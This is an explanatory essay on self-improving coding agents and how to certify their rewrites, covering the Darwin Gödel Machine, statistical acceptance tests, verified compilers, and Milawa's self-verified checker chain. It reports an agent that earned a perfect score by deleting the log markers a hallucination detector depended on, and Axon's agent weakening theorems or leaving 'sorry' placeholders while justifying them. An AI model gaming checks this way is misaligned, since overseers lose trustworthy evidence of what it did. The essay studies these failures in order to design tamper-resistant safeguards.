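The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a coding benchmark. It starts with one agent, made up of a fixed language model and tools for running commands and editing files. At each step it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit code.

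Testing is expensive, so weak agents get fewer tasks. Every child agent first tries 10 tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive tries another 140.

After 80 steps, the best agent's score on this subset of SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. Its changes were ordinary engineering. It could now view a range of lines instead of a whole file, replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task and have another model choose among them.

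Zhang and colleagues also tested the result with other language models and on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Test | Initial agent | Best agent from the SWE-bench run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench subset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench subset, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |

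The gains on Polyglot are good evidence that the agent had learned more than the quirks of one benchmark. But scores used to guide a search tend to exaggerate progress, because the highest of many noisy scores is often a lucky one. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 percent for the initial agent to 38.0 percent for the best one on the 50 tasks used for selection. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain nearly a third smaller.

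The archive matters because the best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and had the system always edit the latest working version, the results were worse.

### A perfect score for deleting the evidence

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. With long inputs, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code put markers in the log whenever it used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

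After two modifications, one agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector had no markers to find. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool calls from the output. The detector was hidden from the agents while they edited their code, and Zhang and colleagues say this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

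Hiding the detector did not help here because the agent could edit the code that produced the detector's input. The score was computed correctly, but from a log that no longer recorded what had happened.

### Successors

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe two newer systems that keep the benchmark but change how they use it. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's whole line of descendants will do. Like the target theorem, this takes later rewrites into account, but it is still an estimate. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in separate periods, so a score from one period may not measure the same thing as a score from the next.

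The agent by Ren, Rong and colleagues, described at the start, also recently made a large gain, but on a different benchmark from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, so the two gains are not comparable.

### A limit on the chance of ever being wrong

A benchmark score can at least be reported with an estimate of how likely it is to be misleading. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose accepting a rewrite only after a statistical test. The system picks a candidate by any method and freezes it. It then runs the old and new versions on the same randomly drawn tasks, none of which were used to choose the candidate.

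Suppose the two versions get different results on 20 tasks, and the new one wins 15 of them. If the new version were no better than the old one, each of these tasks would be at best a coin flip, and the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 flips is 0.021. A test with a 5 percent chance of error would accept the new version.

A 5 percent chance of accepting a useless rewrite is reasonable for one test but not for a long series. If an agent tests 100 useless rewrites at that level and the results are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total error probability for the agent's whole lifetime and give each test a share of it. The chance of ever accepting a non-improvement is at most the sum of these shares, whether or not the tests are independent.

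The shares can follow any schedule that adds up to no more than the total. One option makes them proportional to 1/t², where t is the number of the test. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, a total of 0.05 gives

share of test t = 0.05 × (6/π²) / t² ≈ 0.0304 / t²

| Test | Share | Total used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 0.0304 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 0.0380 |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.0414 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0471 |
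| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0497 |

Fifteen wins out of 20 would pass the first test, because 0.021 is below 0.0304. To pass the tenth test, the new version would need 18. Each test uses up its share even if the candidate fails.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, had gained 11.7 percentage points on the data used to select it. On 25,000 fresh draws it gained 11.9, and the system installed it. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points during selection. On fresh draws it corrected 401 of the old version's errors but made 405 new ones, so the system kept the old version.

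Two decisions are too few to show whether the error limit holds over a long run, so Wu and colleagues simulated thousands of runs in which a program adjusts the settings of a numerical method. Choosing settings from a quick trial of eight tasks led to at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 percent of runs. With the shared error limit, there were no such changes in 2,000 runs, and the final settings solved 77.7 percent of tasks instead of 75.8, but this took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the 5 percent level, with no overall limit, also produced no errors, did slightly better and used fewer evaluations.

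In further simulations with artificial data, the overall limit reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3 and 4 percent to about 0.2 percent. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, which do little harm, and it made the system miss more real improvements. So the case for an overall limit rests mainly on its guarantee, and these experiments don't show that it leads to better agents. The current version of the paper also labels its earlier learning results exploratory because they lack valid certificates.

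### What the statistical bound leaves out

The bound applies to the average score on a declared set or distribution of tasks. It does not limit how bad an accepted non-improvement can be, and it no longer applies if users bring different tasks. Test tasks may be drawn repeatedly from a fixed pool, but the certificate then covers only that pool. The agent must also be unable to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of shares already used. Otherwise, an agent that passed the detector by deleting the markers from its own log could pass this test just as easily.

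The bound also doesn't guarantee progress. The shares shrink toward zero, so later tests need stronger and stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues prove that if no test can produce evidence stronger than some fixed limit, the expected number of rewrites the system ever accepts is finite.

A program correctly certified as having a low error rate can still fail on particular inputs. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) had programs learn a yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher, and compared ways of deciding when they no longer needed the teacher. In the setting where unusual inputs were rarest, a statistical test with a 2 percent error target let 90.7 percent of the programs work without the teacher. None of these exceeded the target, though some could still be wrong on rare inputs. A method that required certainty about every input, based on the examples that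 happened to arrive, let only 4.8 percent work without the teacher.

### Demanding a contract as well as a score

A benchmark gain certifies the benchmark score. Anything else that must be true of the new version needs its own evidence, and a developer can ask for both:

```
install the new version only if
    it scores higher than the old one on fresh tasks, and
    a checker accepts a proof that it keeps the contract
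```

The contract can be a safety policy, a list of permissions, or a requirement that certain functions behave as before. For the agent that deleted its markers, the contract could have required every tool call to write a marker to the log, and the edit that earned the perfect score would have failed the check. Such a proof is realistic because it concerns a few lines of ordinary code around the language model, though nobody can prove that the agent has become better at programming.

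A contract needs checking again when circumstances change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that check permissions to make them more efficient. One optimization stored the result of a permission check and refreshed it only when the user's access token changed version, and it passed every test. The service later introduced delegated permissions, which could be revoked without changing the token's version, and the program kept acting after permission had been revoked.

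In 22 of 48 such histories, the system kept running an unsafe program because of its old scores, although its archive always contained a correct one. Retesting the archive under the new rules and continuing the search gave a correct program in all 48, according to the original tests. Three of the 48 were still unsafe on independently written tests. Such gaps are to be expected because the study's evidence consists of passed tests.

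A proof would have covered the cases the tests missed, but it would not have prevented the original failure. Any proof that the stored answer is safe must assume that every revocation changes the token's version. After the service changes, the proof is still valid but its assumption is false. The unoptimized program checks permission on every request, so it does not need that assumption. If each certificate lists its assumptions, an operator can tell which programs to check again after a change like this.

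The system also needs a rule for when no version passes. Keeping the running program after rejecting a replacement is harmless only while the running program is acceptable. In 14 cases where the running program and both proposed replacements failed, keeping the running program never restored safety, but going back to the original, correct program always did.

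## What has to be trusted, and rewriting the checker itself

Certificates depend on assumptions about tools as well as about the services a program uses. The formal model has to describe the real processor, the solver must not give wrong answers, and the program that runs has to be the one that passed the check. This trusted base differs from method to method:

| Method | Standard for the new code | Formal model | Rules or encoding | Solver or kernel | Unverified stages |
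|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | Safety policy and precondition | Alpha processor | Condition generator and proof rules | Small proof checker | Loading the code |
| CompCert | Behavior of the C source | C subset and assembly language | Calls to external algorithms | Rocq kernel | Before: parts of the front end. After: assembler and linker |
| Alive2 | Refinement of the old function | LLVM IR | Translation into formulas, bound on loops | Z3 | Before: front end. After: back end |
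| Trivet | Refinement of the old function | Integer part of LLVM IR | Program that writes the Lean theorem | Lean kernel | Before: front end, conversion to Lean. After: back end |
| Axon | Behavior of the source program | Axon's language and part of ARM | Floating-point axioms | Lean kernel | Before: parser. After: printer and assembler |
| Equality saturation with the Isabelle checker | Equality under the given rules | Whatever the rules assume | The rules, translation into expressions | Isabelle kernel | After: turning the expression back into code |

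All these methods also depend on the hardware and the operating system, and a change meant to alter behavior needs a correct specification. Some errors in the trusted base are fairly easy to look for. For example, people can check for a faulty solver by running a second one on the same formula. An omission in a formal model is harder to notice, because every proof that uses the model still succeeds.

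### Two mismatches in Axon

macOS reserves the ARM register x18, but Axon's register allocator stored program values there. The machine model permitted this because it describes the hardware and not the operating system. Rinard discovered the problem when a test program gave a different result from its reference version. Axon now has a separate check that prevents programs from using x18, as well as x16 and x17, which the linker uses. Rinard sees no obvious place for such a rule in the machine model, and says that a correctness proof can easily miss it.

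The second mismatch concerns an ARM instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The processor rounds only the final result, but Axon's model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. To see the difference, take a machine that keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02:

```
model:      1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, rounded to 1.02
            1.02 − 1.02 = 0
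processor:  1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001
```

A program that tests whether the result is 0 would take one branch in the model and the other on the processor. One of Axon's optimizations replaces a separate multiplication and addition with this instruction, so it can change a program's output even though the checker accepts its certificate.

Axon's theorems have their intended meaning only if the roughly 200 lines that define the source language and 500 that define the machine are correct. The parser adds about 650 unverified lines, and the program that prints assembly code adds about 580. Together, these four parts make up roughly a twentieth of the project's 38,188 lines of Lean. Rinard scanned them and found them broadly plausible but did not audit them rigorously.

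### Errors around CompCert's proof

CompCert's theorem ends at assembly code, and an ordinary assembler and linker produce the executable. The theorem therefore covers less than the claim on the CompCert website, that the executable behaves exactly as the semantics of the C source specify. The bugs that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not check, the front end and the PowerPC model.

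Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, analyzed where else errors could lead to wrong code. Besides the models of the source and target languages, they point to some of the techniques for calling external algorithms from the compiler. Such calls are risky because a function in Rocq always returns the same result for the same argument, so a proof may treat two calls to f(x) as equal. If f stands for an external program that keeps a counter, the two calls can return different values, and the compiler may then do something the proof ruled out.

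Running a program written in Rocq's own language usually requires extraction, which translates it into an ordinary programming language. *Œuf* (Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues, 2018) describes extraction as a large, complicated process inside the trusted base. It presents a verified compiler that instead translates a subset of Rocq's language directly to assembly.

These gaps seem to cause few errors in practice. Regehr, who co-wrote Yang and colleagues' study, later compiled a million random programs with CompCert, then another million with version 2.1 and heavy inlining, and found no problems in either run. GCC and Clang did nearly as well with their optimizers off, but he expected them to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimization on.

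### More than "the proof compiles"

When an agent writes a proof, something has to decide whether the proof counts. In Trivet, Liao and colleagues accept a refinement proof only under four conditions:

1. The Lean kernel accepts the finished proof.
2. The proof contains neither `sorry` nor `admit`, Lean's placeholders for a missing proof.
3. The proof depends only on Lean's standard axioms.
4. The theorem and the definitions of the old and new functions are unchanged.

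The first condition rules out invalid reasoning. To see why the others are necessary, suppose an agent has to prove that new(x) = old(x) for every x, and this is false when x is 200. The agent could still produce a file that compiles:

| What the agent does | What Lean accepts | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| Writes `sorry` instead of a proof | The theorem, with a warning | 2 |
| Adds the claim as an axiom and cites it | A one-line proof | 3 |
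| Adds the assumption x < 200 | A valid proof of a weaker theorem | 4 |
| Redefines `old` as `new` | A valid proof about the wrong program | 4 |

The kernel alone would not stop any of these. Lean treats the placeholder `sorry` as a special axiom, so the third condition also catches a `sorry` hidden in a lemma that the proof cites.

The agent that wrote Axon tried several of these shortcuts. It sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof as `sorry` and explained why this was acceptable. Rinard says that essentially all such attempts involved difficult proofs. An agent told to make a proof pass is therefore most likely to change the theorem where it is hardest to prove, which may also be where the program is wrong.

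Axon also shows that these conditions need some flexibility. Its Lean code contains six axioms about floating-point arithmetic, which state, among other things, that operations in the source language and on the machine have the same meaning. A gate for Axon would need an approved list that includes these axioms, and somebody would have to read them. Definitions sometimes have to change too. Rinard's agent occasionally got stuck trying to prove a false theorem, and often the fix was to add a check elsewhere in the compiler that made the theorem true. A gate can let an agent propose such changes, but a reviewer should approve them before the gate accepts any proof that uses them.

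Giving the model less to write reduces the number of checks needed. Liao and colleagues skip the axiom check when Trivet refutes a rewrite, because the model then supplies only numbers.

The four conditions stop an agent from changing the definitions but do not catch mistakes already in them. Liao and colleagues started from a Lean model that covered only a simplified part of LLVM, and they added immediate undefined behavior, preconditions and several missing operations. If one of these additions were wrong, a bad optimization could still have a proof that meets all four conditions.

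### Milawa replaces its own checker

An agent that can edit all its own code can also edit the checker. It may have good reason to, since a new checker could be faster or accept shorter certificates. But if the new checker accepted false claims, later certificates would be worthless. Tests cannot rule this out, because the number of possible certificates is unlimited.

Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis described in his 2009 dissertation, solves this problem with proofs. According to the Milawa website, it starts with a simple checker A that people can verify by reading. A verifies a more powerful checker B, B verifies C, and so on up to a full theorem prover.

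Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain the details. Checker A takes up the first 800 lines of a 1,700-line Lisp program, the kernel. The rest of the kernel processes commands to define functions, prove theorems and switch checkers. A accepts only proofs in which every step uses a basic rule of the logic. To replace A with B, the user must first prove the fidelity claim:

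for every x: if B accepts x as a proof, then A accepts some proof p with the same conclusion

B may accept shorter proofs than A, but only of formulas that A could also have accepted. For example, A has no rule that turns "P or Q" into "Q or P". It does have a rule called cut, which derives "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R". With P in place of R, this gives:

```
1. P or Q        given
2. not P or P    basic rule
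3. Q or P        cut, from 1 and 2
```

The second checker accepts the swap as a single step. To justify this, Davis wrote a function that builds the longer proof from the shorter one, and proved that its output always passes A and has the right conclusion. The kernel doesn't have to run this function when it checks a swap, because the fidelity claim requires only that the longer proof exist.

Level 2, the first replacement, adds 26 such rules. The proof of its fidelity claim, written entirely in A's basic steps, involves 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. The proof for level 3 can use the new rules, which makes it much shorter. Level 2's fidelity claim guarantees that A would accept a proof of the same result, even if that proof is too large for anyone to write down. The same argument applies at each later level, so trust in the last checker still depends only on A and the kernel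 around it.

There are eleven levels, counting A as the first. Davis and Myreen measured how the levels affect proof size by writing the same proof at each level and counting its conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | What it adds | Size (million conses) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Failed with over 25 GB in use | – |
| 2 | Rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 8 h 44 min |
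| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1 h 29 min |
| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 47 min |
| 5 | Tracking of assumptions | 1,049 | 52 min |
| 6 | Core of case splitting | 426 | 46 min |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 31 min |
| 8 | Records of rewriting steps | 171 | 24 min |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 129 | 7 min |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditional rules | 58 | 8 min |
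| 11 | All remaining proof methods | 27 | 3 min |

At level 11, the proof is about 300 times smaller than at level 2. The last "checker" is a theorem prover, since it can carry out a series of proof methods as one step. Davis found the fidelity proofs with Milawa's own proof-search methods, through an interface that lets the user skip proofs and add any axiom. The interface is safe to use because the kernel checks every finished proof.

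All the proofs together contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes. Myreen and Davis (2011) report in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* that checking them took 16 hours on an ordinary Lisp system.

The kernel also has to ensure that the program it runs is the one the proof describes. The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the computer runs Lisp code. So whenever a user defines an ordinary function, the kernel creates the Lisp version from the same definition. It also prevents users from redefining kernel functions. If an agent could edit the running copy of its checker after the proof, the proof would no longer apply.

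### Down to machine code

The levels above the kernel depend on the logic being sound, the kernel following it, and the Lisp system running the kernel correctly. In 2011, people still had to judge the first two by reading. For the third, they had to trust an ordinary Lisp system, because the existing verified one was too slow and could not use enough memory. Myreen therefore built Jitawa, a Lisp system with about 8,200 verified machine instructions.

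Davis and Myreen then used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove all three properties and combine them in one theorem. Under this theorem, whatever input Milawa receives when running on Jitawa, it either stops with an error message or reports only theorems that are true in Milawa's logic. A system that always stopped immediately would also satisfy the theorem, but Jitawa completed all eleven levels in sequence. This took five days, about eight times as long as on the ordinary Lisp system.

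Verification uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel. One was a missing entry in a table of functions, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen don't see how either could lead to a false theorem. But both bugs appear in the printed dissertation, and many careful readers had missed them.

The whole project took about four person-years. It still relies on HOL4, a model of part of the x86 processor, the operating system, and the definition of truth in Milawa's logic. But nobody has to trust the eleven checkers separately.

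### Why Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, seems to rule out a system that verifies itself. Under the theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it can prove basic facts about arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "this system has no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system can prove "if the system is consistent, then G". A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, because it would then also prove G.

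Three claims about checkers are easy to confuse here:

```
consistency:  A accepts no proof of 0 = 1
soundness:    for every F, if A accepts a proof of F, then F is true
fidelity:     for every F, if B accepts a proof of F,
              then A accepts a proof of F
```

If A's logic is consistent, it cannot prove the first claim. It cannot prove the second either, because the second implies the first when F is 0 = 1. Milawa needs only the third, the fidelity claim, which does not imply that A is right. If A's logic were inconsistent, it would prove every formula, so the fidelity claim would hold for any B. The claim therefore guarantees only that B is consistent if A is.

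B is limited to proving what A could already prove. Suppose B had all of A's rules plus an axiom stating that A is consistent. B could then prove A's consistency in one step, but A cannot prove it if A is consistent. The fidelity claim would therefore be false, and a sound A would not accept a proof of it. Milawa's later levels make proofs much shorter but do not extend the logic. A Gödel machine that replaces its own proof searcher has the same limit, because it cannot prove the consistency of its own axioms.

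The HOL4 proof shows that Milawa's logic is consistent, but it uses a stronger logic. Proving HOL4's own logic consistent requires a still stronger one. Davis and Myreen describe how John Harrison proved the consistency of higher-order logic, the logic of the HOL provers, by adding an axiom. Without it, he could prove the consistency only of a weaker version with one axiom removed.

### What a self-rewriting agent may edit

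Developers of a self-rewriting agent can keep the checker outside the code the agent may edit, or let the agent install a new checker only with a proof like Milawa's.

A fixed checker is simpler and probably the better choice for most agents, although people then have to make every improvement to it. The developers also have to protect the specifications, the formal definitions, the list of approved axioms, and the code that installs accepted versions. Otherwise the agent could tamper with what the checker checks instead of the checker itself, like the agent that removed the markers from its own log.

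Replacing the checker is worth considering when certificates become too large, as they did at Milawa's first level. But some code has to stay fixed. In Milawa, no replacement can change the `switch` command or the definition of A. The fidelity claim guarantees only that the new checker is sound. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that accepts no proofs at all would be safe but useless. An agent that installed one could not use it to prove the fidelity claim for another replacement, so the agent might be unable to replace that checker. To prevent this, developers could also require a new checker to accept every certificate that the old one accepted. Milawa's levels are designed to accept all earlier kinds of proof step, although the kernel does not require it.

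Combining the two approaches seems most practical for code certificates. Developers would keep a proof assistant's kernel fixed and let the agent rewrite the smaller program that checks certificates for individual edits. The agent could install a new version only if the kernel accepted a proof of the same correctness theorem as before. Axon's agent extended its certificate checker in much this way, but a self-rewriting agent would also have to keep the old checker until the new proof was finished. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because the correctness theorem concerns ordinary programs and Lean does not have to prove its own consistency. Trivet's fourth condition matters most for this proof, because an agent that could weaken the correctness theorem could install a checker that accepts bad certificates for every later edit.
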